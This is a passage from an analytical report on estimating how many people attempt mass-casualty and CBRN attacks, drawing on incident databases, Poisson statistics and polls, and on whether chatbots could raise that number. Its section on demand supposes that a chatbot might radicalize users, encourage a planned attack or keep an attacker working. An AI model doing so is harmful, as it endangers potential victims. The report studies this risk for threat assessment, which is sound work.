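# How many people want to commit mass-casualty attacks, and whether conversational AI could change the number

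## What a threat model counts, from wanting to attack to causing harm

A threat model is a structured estimate of how a particular kind of harm could come about and how much of it to expect. Analysts who build one for terrorism start by estimating how many people might attack, how often they would try, and what would follow if they succeeded. A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure many people, though researchers set different thresholds for "many". Attackers may use ordinary weapons, such as firearms and explosives, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

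The estimate starts from a whole population, such as the adults of one country. A few of them want to cause mass death. Fewer still start serious work toward it, and some of those give up. Many of those who attempt an attack fail. The rest cause the harm that the analyst is estimating.

Much of the debate about artificial intelligence concerns lone actors, meaning individuals or groups of up to about five people who plan an attack without direction from an organization or a state. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses the older term "lone wolf" and counts Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", as one. Omar Mateen also qualifies because he had a jihadist motive but no instructions from the Islamic State or formal links with it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, does not qualify because more than five of its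 members worked on its weapons.

### The formula and a worked example

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, reduce the chain to three factors, a breakdown they call standard in risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is the number of attacks people try to carry out in a year, including those that fail. The success rate is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the harm done if it does. Expected harm is the long-run average. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year of an attack that kills 50 people, the expected harm is five deaths a year.

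For the question of how many people want to attack, the attempt rate is too coarse, because it lumps together the number of attackers and how busy they are. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, separate the number of actors from the attempts each one makes in a year. The number of actors can then be split again, into a population and the share of it that takes up the work:

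attempt rate = population × intent rate × attempts per person

The intent rate is the share of a population that begins serious work on a given kind of attack in a year. Researchers state it per million person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year. Righetti, whose model of bioterrorism has six parameters, calls this the "radicalization rate" and counts work as serious after roughly a month of effort. "Attempts per person" covers only people who have begun serious work, and it can be well below one because someone who gives up after six weeks is counted but has made no attempt.

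An intent rate is a base rate, which is how often something happens in a defined population before anyone knows anything about the individual case. The choice of population matters. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The base rate for trained biologists therefore differs from the base rate for all adults, and an analyst who multiplies either rate by the wrong population will get a meaningless estimate.

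An invented country of 100 million adults shows how the pieces fit. None of the values below is an estimate of anything real.

| Step | Invented value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million adults | 100 million people |
| Intent rate | 0.2 per million person-years | 20 people begin work each year |
| Attempts per person | 0.1 | 2 attempts a year |
| Success rate | 5% | 0.1 successful attacks a year |
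| Severity | 50 deaths per success | 5 expected deaths a year |

If the intent rate doubles, 40 people begin work, four attempts follow, and the expected harm rises to 10 deaths a year. Doubling the success rate to 10 percent has the same effect on expected harm, as does doubling the population, the attempts per person or the deaths per attack. Multiplying these factors is useful mainly because it puts a change in how many people want to attack on the same scale as a change in how effective their attacks are.

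### When the factors depend on one another

The doubling rule holds only if the other factors stay the same, and often they will not. Suppose that, of the two yearly attempts in the invented country, one comes from a skilled person with a 9 percent chance of success and the other from an unskilled person with a 1 percent chance. Together they average the 5 percent in the table. If the number of attempts doubles and all the newcomers are unskilled, the four attempts yield 0.12 successes a year, or 6 expected deaths, up from 5. If all the newcomers are skilled, the figure is 14. Multiplying the averages would give 10 in both cases.

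A change in one factor can also change another. Righetti's intuition is that a person who expects a weapon to take a year of work, with a 1 percent chance of success, has less reason to begin than one who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. In the invented country, a tool that doubled the success rate might also lead people to make a third attempt each year. Expected harm would then triple to 15 deaths, even though the tool directly increased only the success rate.

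Well before chatbots, terrorism researchers were arguing about an older version of the formula, in which risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. RAND's 2005 monograph *Estimating Terrorism Risk* defines threat as the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. Vulnerability is the probability of damage given an attack, and consequence is the size and type of the damage. The three correspond loosely to attempt rate, success rate and severity. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, finds that the literature mostly defines risk by the same three components.

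Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, described ways that multiplying these terms can misdirect spending on protection. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argued that the formula omits correlations among its terms, which can reverse its rankings. In the invented country, simple multiplication implies that an influence that doubles attempts would bring deaths to 10, while one that raises the success rate by half, to 7.5 percent, would bring them to 7.5. But if the extra attempts all come from unskilled people, the first influence would bring deaths to only 6, making the second one worse.

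Brown and Cox also objected that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can act on what they know. They may know things the analysts do not, and if they learn which targets the analysts consider likely, they can choose others and make the estimate wrong. That seems a serious problem for a government deciding which buildings to guard. It is probably less serious for an estimate of how many people in a country begin work on an attack, since few of them will have seen the estimate.

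How much of the formula is worth keeping depends on its use. In a 2010 review, a committee of the National Academies (*Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*) judged it philosophically suitable to treat risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequences when breaking it into parts. That function need not be a product, so an analyst can accept the list of things to estimate but refuse to multiply their averages, which is roughly the position the objections support. The product is still a reasonable first calculation, provided the analyst then asks who the additional attackers would be and what made them try.

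### Approving, wanting, planning and attempting

The early steps cause more confusion than the arithmetic, because people use words like "extremist" or "intent" to mean several different things.

Approval of violence is an opinion, and someone who tells a pollster that bombings are sometimes justified may never have imagined carrying one out. Wanting to commit an attack is a personal wish, which someone can have without taking any steps toward it. Planning begins when the person puts effort in, and an attempt begins when they go ahead with the attack, even if it fails.

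People do not always move through these stages in order. A member of a group may help with a plot out of loyalty while privately doubting the cause, and someone may feel a strong wish to kill that they think is wrong. The size of each group still matters. If only a tiny fraction of those who approve of an attack ever plan one, a large change in approval might come with almost no change in attempts, and a small change in the number of planners could matter more.

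The evidence for each also differs. Researchers can ask about approval in surveys. A wish to attack leaves little trace unless the person talks or writes about it. Planning comes to light when the police or an acquaintance notices it, and incident databases mainly record attempts. We therefore can't use an opinion poll to estimate what share of people intend to attack, or conclude from a year without recorded incidents that nobody wanted to.

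The terms can also mislead. The intent rate counts only people who have begun serious work, so despite its name it belongs with planning. Righetti's term, "radicalization rate", can be misread because radicalization usually means coming to accept violence for a cause (in opinion) or to take part in it (in action). A chatbot might shift a thousand users' opinions without changing Righetti's rate. RAND defines people as a threat only when they have both the intent and the capability to do damage, so a low threat may mean that hardly anyone is willing, or that many are willing but hardly any are able. A technology that gives people skills would affect these two situations very differently.

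### The demand side, and models that leave it fixed

The demand side of a threat model covers who wants to attack, how many of them there are and how often they try. In a capability-only model, demand is fixed, or nearly so, and AI changes only what people can do.

Much of the public argument about AI and biological weapons concerns AI giving skills to people who already want to attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) outlines a version it attributes to the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which the people who know how to make a bioweapon and the people who want to use one overlap little or not at all, and AI lets the second group acquire the skills of the first. Neither group grows in this version. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly fears that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them will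 eventually use an easy way to kill millions. In his argument, the number of such people is uncertain, but AI does not make them malicious.

The central quantity in these models is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using an AI system. Uplift varies with the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their lack of expertise and the difficulty of the physical work. Organized groups can pool skills and facilities, so they can do more with the same information. Insiders can get around verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. The review recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for different users and levels of expertise. In the formula, uplift changes the success rate of particular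 people, and its effect on total harm depends on how many of those people try.

There are decent reasons to hold demand fixed. A researcher can give novices a laboratory task, with and without an AI model, and count how many finish. No one could run an equivalent trial on the wish to commit mass murder. Even so, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the risk-research organization SaferAI object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do rather than for risk, and that analyses of capability alone often miss how the people who pose the threat behave.

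Their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), lets every factor vary. They built nine scenarios of cyberattack and estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. They distinguish "efficacy uplift", a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger quantity of attacks. No one factor accounted for most of the added risk across the scenarios. For one scenario they also asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, which varied much more for quantities, including the number of actors and attempts, than for probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count has no such limit. The results do not carry over directly to mass killing, because cybercrime can be profitable and cybercriminals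 can make repeated attempts. But they do show that omitting the number of attackers from a model can exclude a large part of both the risk and the uncertainty.

If AI led to more attempts, that would not by itself show that it had made more people want to attack. Someone who has wanted to for years may begin only once an attack looks feasible. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI-assisted planning to raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, because it enlarges the pool of people capable of an attack. Yet they judge that battlefield skills brought home from war zones are unlikely to raise the attempt rate, because skill improves execution and not motivation. This seems inconsistent, since the same could be said of planning advice.

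Conversational AI, meaning chatbots that hold a dialogue with the user, might act on demand more directly, by three routes:

- Radicalization: a chatbot might bring someone to accept violence who did not accept it before, or to take part in it. If enough of those people went on to begin work, the intent rate would rise.
- Encouragement: a chatbot might strengthen the resolve of a person already inclined to violence, so that a wish becomes a plan or a plan becomes an attempt. That could raise the intent rate or the attempts per person.
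- Persistence: a chatbot might keep someone working who would otherwise have given up. Persistence is the length of time a person with intent goes on before stopping, and it can affect both the attempts per person and the success rate, since more months of work give more chances to get something right.

Any of these effects could also work in reverse, if a chatbot talked a person out of an attack or discouraged them. The effects are also hard to separate. Kempkey and colleagues warn of double counting when several pathways to harm have a common driver. A single long conversation could be such a driver, since in it a chatbot might win a person over to violence, urge them on and keep them company through setbacks. An analyst who estimated these as three separate effects and multiplied them together could count one influence three times.

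## Counting attempts from incident records

The obvious way to estimate an attempt rate is to count past attempts and divide by the number of years. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) contains over 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020, according to the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), the University of Maryland research consortium that runs it. START also keeps a separate database of about 600 events involving CBRN weapons. For a lone actor who sets out to cause an epidemic, a case central to the debate about AI, researchers have only a dozen or so loosely comparable cases. With so few, the estimate depends as much on the rules for what to include as on the events themselves.

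### How an event enters a database

According to START, the GTD's compilers work mainly from media articles and electronic news archives, and to a lesser extent from existing datasets, books and journals. For each incident, they code details such as the date, place, weapon, target, casualties and perpetrator. According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, an incident qualifies only if someone other than a state intentionally uses or threatens violence to achieve a political, economic, religious or social goal through intimidation or coercion. A person who wanted to kill as many strangers as possible but had no message to send might therefore not count as a terrorist.

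The record also has a gap, and the way it was collected changed over time. Pinkerton, a private security agency, collected the data up to 1997, and two other organizations did so until 2011. The data for 1993 are missing. After collection moved to Maryland in 2012, the staff searched many more news sources and used machine learning to find articles about attacks, according to START's *History of the GTD*. START cautions users about comparing levels of attacks across such changes, since an analyst unaware of them could easily mistake better searching for more terrorism.

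Righetti points out that a plot might not appear in the GTD if police foil it or the plotters give up. START's newer database of terrorism and targeted violence in the United States does include such plots. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook*, last updated in October 2026, classifies a plot as "foiled" if an outsider such as a police officer, an informant or a relative stops it, and as "failed" if it collapses because the attacker has a change of heart or the weapon does not work. A bomb that goes off at its target and hurts nobody is a "successful" attack, because the attack took place. An incident counts as mass-casualty if at least four people were killed or injured, or if the attacker intended to kill or injure that many.

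A foiled plot enters the data only if the plotter had identified a potential target and taken at least one preparatory step, such as acquiring a weapon, raising money or writing a manifesto. The coders leave out hoaxes, threats that sources describe as not credible, and threats without a preparatory step, even when prosecutors brought charges. These rules are sensible for a database of attacks but less suitable for estimating intent, because someone who had worked for months without identifying a potential target would not be counted.

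### From 517 cases to 13

*Pick Your POICN* argues that most scholarship on CBRN terrorism has relied on theorizing or a handful of famous cases, partly because researchers lacked a comprehensive database. It introduced START's Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors, which contains 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, describe the database as covering more than 517 cases of "pursuit or attempted use" since 1990. Of these, 400 involved chemical agents, 107 biological agents, 55 radiological material and 18 nuclear material. These add up to 580 because some incidents involved more than one kind of agent.

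POICN's successor is a database on violent non-state actors, a term that includes insurgents and cults as well as terrorists. It covers deliberate events that involve actual, planned or threatened violence by people who are not under a state's operational control. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events between 1990 and 2024. Only 284 of these were attacks or attempted attacks, so an estimate of the attempt rate should start from that number. In the other 309, the plotters gave up or the authorities stepped in before an attack.

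Righetti used a 2024 version of the same database to see how often people who want a CBRN weapon manage to get one, so the "attempts" in the table are attempts to obtain a weapon.

| Who was trying, and for what | Attempts to obtain a weapon | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, any CBRN weapon | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals, any CBRN weapon | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Anyone, biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
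| Individuals, biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

It would be a mistake to use the 45 percent as the success rate in the risk formula, because it measures how often people obtained weapons, not how often they killed anyone with them. Righetti suspects that even the rate of obtaining weapons is biased toward successes, which are easier to observe than failures. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in Binder's tally, public sources confirm deaths from the CBRN agent itself in only 65, or 23 percent. Confirmed deaths over 35 years totaled 546, although Binder could not establish a number for 28 of the attacks.

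The count of 82 attempts by individuals also leaves out some lone actors, because START has a separate category for small autonomous cells, typically of two to nine people. These cells account for 7.8 percent of events, or about 46, but only some would be small enough to fit Righetti's definition of a lone wolf.

Elsewhere, Righetti cites the same database for only 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, far fewer than 130 or even 48. The number is lower because Righetti started with the 48 and removed every case that the database labels as a toxin, a step that only the appendix describes. Toxins, such as ricin, are poisons that living organisms produce. They do not spread from person to person, so they cannot start an epidemic, which is what Righetti models. The 35 excluded cases may still matter a great deal to someone estimating the risk of poisoning.

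Even 13 probably overstates how many people would have tried to cause an epidemic. Righetti also draws on a case-by-case review by Rose Hadshar, who asked which organizations that pursued CBRN weapons would have sought pandemic agents if the biology had been feasible. Hadshar found one strong case and six possible ones between 1970 and 2024, and put the expected number at about 2.5. Righetti settled on two events in 30 years, adjusting up for cases that never became public and down because engineering a virus is a very specific ambition.

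To turn this count into a rate, Righetti's appendix halves the 13 to allow for education, then divides by 21 million people with science or engineering degrees over 30 years. That gives about 0.01 per million person-years. The main text gives the same rate for the two events, but two events among 21 million people over 30 years would come to about 0.003. This threefold discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the count itself.

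Other researchers use different criteria. Righetti cites W. Seth Carus, who found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom acquired one. These counts could all be correct, but "the number of bioterrorism attempts" is undefined until a researcher specifies which agents, actors and years to include and how far the plotters had to get.

### What the records miss

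START compiles its CBRN databases entirely from public sources, without restricted government files or interviews with investigators. Its coders may therefore never learn of an arrest that the police don't publicize. Righetti quotes an official American assessment that there is "no mandatory incident reporting requirement" for ideologically motivated crimes that state and local authorities handle themselves, and adds that agencies may choose not to publicize a case. The count for a given year can also rise years later, because some cases surface late and START searched past years again for missed events during its latest updates.

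Righetti uses ricin to illustrate what this could mean. Public lists include about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true "intention rate" was above 10 a year, more than 30 times as high.

Secret cases may explain only part of the gap. Righetti took the eight incidents from Wikipedia, and a more thorough search of public material would find more. START's experimental database of criminal CBRN events, which mostly covers 2014 to 2023, contains about 20 involving ricin, though not necessarily all in the United States. Binder also mentions five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012, or about 0.4 a year from those alone. Another part of the gap may arise because the specialists were talking about intent, and many people with intent never get as far as an incident. The rest depends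 on expert opinion about cases that outsiders cannot check. That opinion is decent evidence that 0.3 a year is too low, but much weaker evidence for any particular higher figure.

START's main CBRN event database also leaves out purely criminal cases, including four of those five attacks on the president. A companion database of identified individuals, which does include criminals, covers 184 people who acted alone, and 136 of them had criminal motives. Twelve individuals in that database, all with criminal motives, carried out plots that killed at least five people each and 203 in total. An analyst who counts only ideological attacks therefore misses most of the lone actors who have sought or used these weapons. If a chatbot did encourage someone to poison strangers, the harm to the victims would be the same whether or not the attack was classified as ideological.

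Abandoned plans are even harder to count, because often only the planner knows about them. Binder found 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in 12 of them the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder adds that many successful conventional attackers may have first explored a CBRN attack and dropped the idea, though nobody has demonstrated this. Righetti found only three events in the database that counted as "proto-plots", and thought the number was too low. The records are therefore weakest on persistence, because a person who works on a plot for two months and then loses interest leaves nothing for a journalist to report.

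Some biases make the numbers too large. A coder who took hoaxes and idle boasts at face value would count people who never meant to attack. Open courts also distort comparisons between countries. The United States accounts for 21 percent of events in the main CBRN database and 62 percent in the criminal one, and Binder thinks the relative openness of American courts is a more likely explanation than an unusual number of plotters. A country's count can also depend heavily on one official announcement. Chinese authorities reported 22 events in 1998, all by a single group, and only two in the rest of the period from 1990 to 2024.

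### Waves, imitation and a few very large attacks

The 593 events over 35 years average 17 a year, but no year since 2017 has had more than 10. Binder traces the main surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency, and every attack recorded since 2021 has been in Ukraine or Russia. The overall average is therefore of little use for estimating how many lone actors to expect in a country at peace.

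Conventional terrorism comes in waves too. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and that people with no group connections committed half of them. Extrapolating from the quiet years would have underestimated the later number by a factor of three, and extrapolating from a peak will probably overestimate what follows.

Imitation is one possible cause of such waves. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them, and suggests that a widely reported event could likewise prompt several attempts at bioterrorism. The COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made the Islamic State or al-Qaeda pay more attention to biological weapons, which is some evidence against this. But that evidence is limited, because a natural pandemic is not an attack that someone can copy,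 and lone actors may respond differently from organizations.

Imitation also makes a count less informative than it looks. Suppose every independent attack prompts exactly one copy. Fifteen attacks a year would then reflect seven or eight independent decisions, and the yearly total would vary more by chance. Its standard deviation would be about 5.5 attacks, compared with 3.9 if all the attackers acted independently.

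Death tolls are more uneven than the number of attacks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, counted 3,577 people killed in politically motivated attacks on US soil from 1975 through 2025. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed 2,979 of them, or 83 percent, and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed another 168. The average is 70 deaths a year, or 12 excluding September 11 and 8 excluding both.

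Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Averages of such data stabilize slowly. If, hypothetically, attacks ten times as deadly were only ten times as rare, those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people would cause as many deaths in the long run as those that kill between 10 and 100. But a record of several decades might contain dozens of the smaller attacks and none of the larger. An average of that record would omit half of the long-run deaths from these two classes, and an analyst could not tell from the data that anything was missing.

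This affects severity most, but it also affects the attempt rate through the casualty threshold a study uses to decide which attacks to count. A study that counts only attacks that killed at least 100 people will have very few events to work with. Lowering the threshold to four casualties adds many more, but most of those were committed by people who may never have considered killing thousands.

### Two events in thirty years

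Even a perfect record of a rare event would leave the rate uncertain, because the number that happens in any period is partly luck. The usual way to describe the luck is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number of events in a period is λ, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). If we expect two events in 30 years, the chance of seeing exactly two is only 27 percent. The chance of seeing none is 14 percent, and so is the chance of seeing four or more.

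We know the count and want to estimate the expected number. When the count is two, as in Righetti's estimate, the 95 percent interval for the expected number runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a 30-fold range. If the expected number were 0.24, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of seeing two or more events, and if it were 7.2, there would be the same chance of seeing two or fewer. Two events in 30 years could therefore come from a process that produces an average of one every 124 years or one every four.

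The interval narrows as the count grows:

| Events in 30 years | 95% interval for the expected number | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 13 | 6.9 to 22 | 3.2 |
| 48 | 35 to 64 | 1.8 |
| 450 (15 a year) | 409 to 494 | 1.2 |

For the 21 million graduates in Righetti's appendix, the interval around two events runs from about 0.0004 to 0.011 per million person-years. This range includes both the 0.003 that follows from the arithmetic and the 0.01 in the main text.

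The larger counts in the table have narrower intervals, but they measure different things. Counting all 48 individuals who sought biological agents gives a fairly precise rate for a group made up mostly of people seeking toxins. An analyst must then guess how many of them would have wanted an epidemic, which makes the estimate uncertain again. The intervals also account only for chance, not for events missing from the public record. If that record contained only one in every 30 events, as some specialists' view of ricin would imply, the top of the first interval would rise from 7 events in 30 years to more than 200. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for viruses, but no public data rule it out.

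### How long a doubling would go unnoticed

If chatbots increased the number of attempts, incident records might not show it for years. Suppose the rate of two events in 30 years had doubled in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chance of no events in the next four years would be 59 percent, compared with 77 percent if the rate had not changed. Four years without an event is therefore only slight evidence that the rate has stayed the same.

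Evidence of a change would build up slowly, even over decades. If the rate doubled, we would expect four events in the next 30 years, but there would be a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer, which is no more than the count before the doubling. Seeing four would not be conclusive either, because there would be a 14 percent chance of four or more even if the rate had not changed.

Suppose an analyst reports an increase only when the count reaches a level that an unchanged rate would reach less than 5 percent of the time, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate. The analyst then has to wait until the old rate would have produced about nine events and the doubled rate about 18, and report an increase if the count reaches 15. That wait is about 136 years if the old rate was two events in 30 years, and about seven months if it was 15 events a year.

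Both figures are optimistic because they assume that attackers act independently and that the analyst knows the old rate exactly, which is far from true after two events. If every attack prompted one copycat attack, detection would take more than a year instead of seven months. Smaller changes are also much harder to detect than a doubling. At 15 events a year, detecting a 20 percent rise by the same standard would take about 11 years.

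Broad categories of violence are common enough that a change in their rate can be detected sooner. The Diamondback (2025), the University of Maryland's student newspaper, reported that START's US database contained more than 1,800 events for 2023 and 2024, and that START's researchers had found 25 percent more events in the first two months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. If events in early 2024 occurred at the average pace for those two years, that would be a rise from about 150 to 188, which is about the smallest increase that chance would not easily explain. START later reported that terrorism events against government targets rose from 50 in 2024 to 125 in 2025, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

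Even a real change in the count may come from wider news coverage or a change in who collects the data, rather than from more attackers. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended its funding for the US database, which it had supported with $3 million. START then sought donations and explored paid subscriptions. If the work had stopped, a later team with different sources and practices could have introduced the same kind of break in the data that the GTD already has.

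Analysts can shorten the wait by tracking events more common than the attacks they fear, such as foiled plots or arrests for possessing toxins. They must then assume that these events rise and fall with the attacks. Binder's data give some reason to doubt this, even within a single database. The yearly numbers of CBRN attacks and of plots that never became attacks do not track each other closely. When the Islamic State's attacks surged and then collapsed, the plots did the same one to two years later.

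## Estimating intent from beliefs, comparisons and expert judgment

When there are too few attempts to estimate the intent rate by counting them, researchers have to estimate it indirectly. They can estimate how many people hold a belief that might justify mass killing and what share of them act on it. They can also take the rate of a better-recorded kind of violence and adjust it, or ask experts for a number. Righetti used all three methods, along with a count of past cases, to estimate the rate for lone actors who want to cause an epidemic. The results differ by a factor of five million, from 0.00002 to 100 per million person-years.

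### Separate pyramids for opinion and action

The belief method is a single multiplication:

people who begin in a year = people who hold the belief × share of them who act in a year

Polls can roughly estimate the number of believers. The share who act is harder to estimate, and for years theorists of radicalization paid it little attention. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) reviews the models that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. One of the best known, Moghaddam's "staircase", has six floors that narrow toward the top. People who justify terrorism are on the third floor and people who join a terrorist group are on the fourth, so moving from opinion to action means climbing just one more floor. Two New York Police Department analysts who studied eleven jihadist plots treated the commitment to act as a natural extension of the ideology.

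McCauley and Moskalenko, psychologists at Bryn Mawr College, propose two pyramids instead. The opinion pyramid has people who are neutral about a cause at its base, then those who sympathize with it, then those who think it justifies violence, and at the top those who feel a personal moral duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists, to those who commit political violence and finally terrorism. A person's place in one pyramid does not determine their place in the other. According to START's summary of the work, McCauley and Moskalenko separate opinion from action because 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them.

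Some people also act without first holding the beliefs. McCauley and Moskalenko point to cases collected by the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, in which men joined a militant group through friends or relatives and picked up its ideology afterward, so a count of believers would have missed them.

Grievances are also a weak predictor of whether a person will act. A 2010 study that McCauley and Moskalenko describe compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. Both groups felt excluded from society and distrusted the government, and many in each had gone through an identity crisis. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, gone to university and held a job. The samples are small, but such comparisons are rare because most researchers study only terrorists.

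In separate work on lone actors, McCauley and Moskalenko stress means and opportunity, which implies that the share of people who act could rise or fall even if everyone's beliefs stayed the same. When some scholars compared QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, to the Islamic State, Moskalenko and McCauley warned that trying to deradicalize its followers would probably do more harm than good. McCauley (2020) suggests that programs might be better at turning people away from violence if they stopped trying to change their opinions.

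### What polls about violence measure

The number of believers is also hard to measure. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) report in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* that surveys have put the share of Americans who support political violence between 8 and 40 percent. They suspected that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated these results, so they ran four survey experiments that asked about specific acts of violence. Their median estimate was 2.9 percent, compared with a median of 18.5 percent for the earlier estimates.

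Inattentive responses inflate the estimates so much because of how the answers are coded. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered*, an account of the research, explains that earlier surveys offered no "I don't know" option, so people with no interest in politics picked an answer arbitrarily. On the usual scale, four of the five answers count as accepting violence. Suppose that 3 percent of people really support it and that a fifth of the sample clicks at random. Four-fifths of the random answers, or 16 percent of the sample, would count as accepting violence. Adding the real supporters among the other respondents would bring the poll's result to about 18 percent. The one-fifth is invented, but the example shows that a modest amount of carelessness could produce nearly all of the gap.

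Kalmoe and Mason, whose work was among the critique's targets, replied that both teams' tests link violent views to partisan contexts and that Westwood and colleagues played this down. This dispute is mainly about whether party politics drives the hostility, so it matters less for estimating how many people might be violent.

High figures have continued to appear. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* describes an annual national survey in which 26.2 percent of respondents in 2024 thought violence usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political aims. This is a generous test, because each respondent has 17 chances to endorse an item by mistake. If 1 percent of people endorsed each item by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 16 percent would endorse at least one. The same careless people probably make most of the mistakes, which would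 lower the 16 percent. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) reports on a survey at Ohio State University that used AI to ask follow-up questions and found far fewer supporters than recent polls. In one of those polls, 24 percent of people said that violence is justified in some instances.

### Attacks per million people

A researcher can find the share who act by dividing the number of attacks by the size of the group the attackers came from. Rose Hadshar did this for a range of groups in *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, using Global Terrorism Database figures for 2010 to 2019. There was about one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide, and about one for every 3 million in Western countries. Northern Irish nationalists had the highest rate, at roughly 60 attacks per million people a year. Opponents of abortion in the United States and environmentalists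 in both the United States and Britain were among the groups with rates below 0.1 per million.

These rates depend heavily on who goes into the denominator. Hadshar's appendices list several possible denominators for each group, and dividing the same attacks by each of them gives very different answers:

| Group | Size | Attacks a year | Attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland: voters for nationalist parties | 757,000 | 24.7 | 33 |
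| Northern Ireland: people who call themselves nationalists | 434,000 | 24.7 | 57 |
| Northern Ireland: people with "a lot of sympathy" for republican violence | 94,300 | 24.7 | 262 |
| United States: all Muslims | 2,550,000 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| United States: Muslims who say suicide bombing is sometimes justified | 179,000 | 4.2 | 23 |
| United States: Muslims who say it is often justified | 25,500 | 4.2 | 165 |

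Hadshar warns against reading the figures as a ranking. The groups included were those with readily available data, and the estimates of their size sometimes come from a single poll taken in a different year from the attacks. Most of the attacks killed nobody, so the rate of attacks by people who want to kill everyone must be far lower. The figures also count attacks, not attackers, so a small cell that plants ten bombs raises the rate as much as ten people who plant one each.

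Survey inflation also affects these estimates. The denominator for the American right is the 77 million Republicans who, according to polls, think political violence is sometimes justified, and for the left it is 57 million Democrats. Together that is more than half of all American adults. If those polls overstate support as much as Westwood and colleagues found elsewhere, the rate for the right would rise from 0.2 attacks per million supporters to about 1.3.

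If a poll overstates how many people in a group hold a belief, the calculated share of believers who act will be too small. The two errors cancel when an analyst multiplies the numbers to estimate how many people in that group will act. They don't cancel when the analyst applies the share to another group whose size comes from a different kind of evidence, as anyone estimating the risk of a new kind of attack must do.

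The share also depends on how far people have already acted on their beliefs. In 2013 the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer estimated that at most one in nine Western jihadists who went abroad to fight later joined a plot at home, even though they had already left their families and risked death for the cause. One in nine is still thousands of times the share among people who only express an opinion.

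Righetti's figures allow a rough check on this. About 29 Americans a year joined foreign jihadist organizations between 2001 and 2017, or one for every 6,300 of those whose poll answers suggested they thought suicide bombing could be justified. If at most one in nine of the people who joined later took part in a domestic plot, that would be at most one plotter a year for every 57,000 believers. Counting jihadist attacks in the United States directly, Righetti gets one for every 115,500, which is consistent with that limit, although both figures rely on the same polls for the number of believers.

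### Beliefs that might justify an epidemic

Righetti applies the method to three sets of beliefs (apocalyptic, misanthropic and radical environmentalist) whose extreme versions might lead someone to want an epidemic. No poll measures how many people hold these beliefs, so Righetti compared the size of their online forums, and the number of internet searches for them, with the figures for mainstream movements of known size. The two measures can give very different results. Misanthropy is between 5 and 12 percent as popular as environmentalism by forum membership but 240 percent as popular by searches, presumably because many people who look up the word do not hate humanity.

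For the share who act, Righetti looked at American jihadists, the American far right and British environmental protesters. The rates ran from one person in 828 a year, for protesters charged with an offense, to one in 4.5 million, for environmentalists who killed someone. Righetti settled on a range between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000. The full calculation is as follows:

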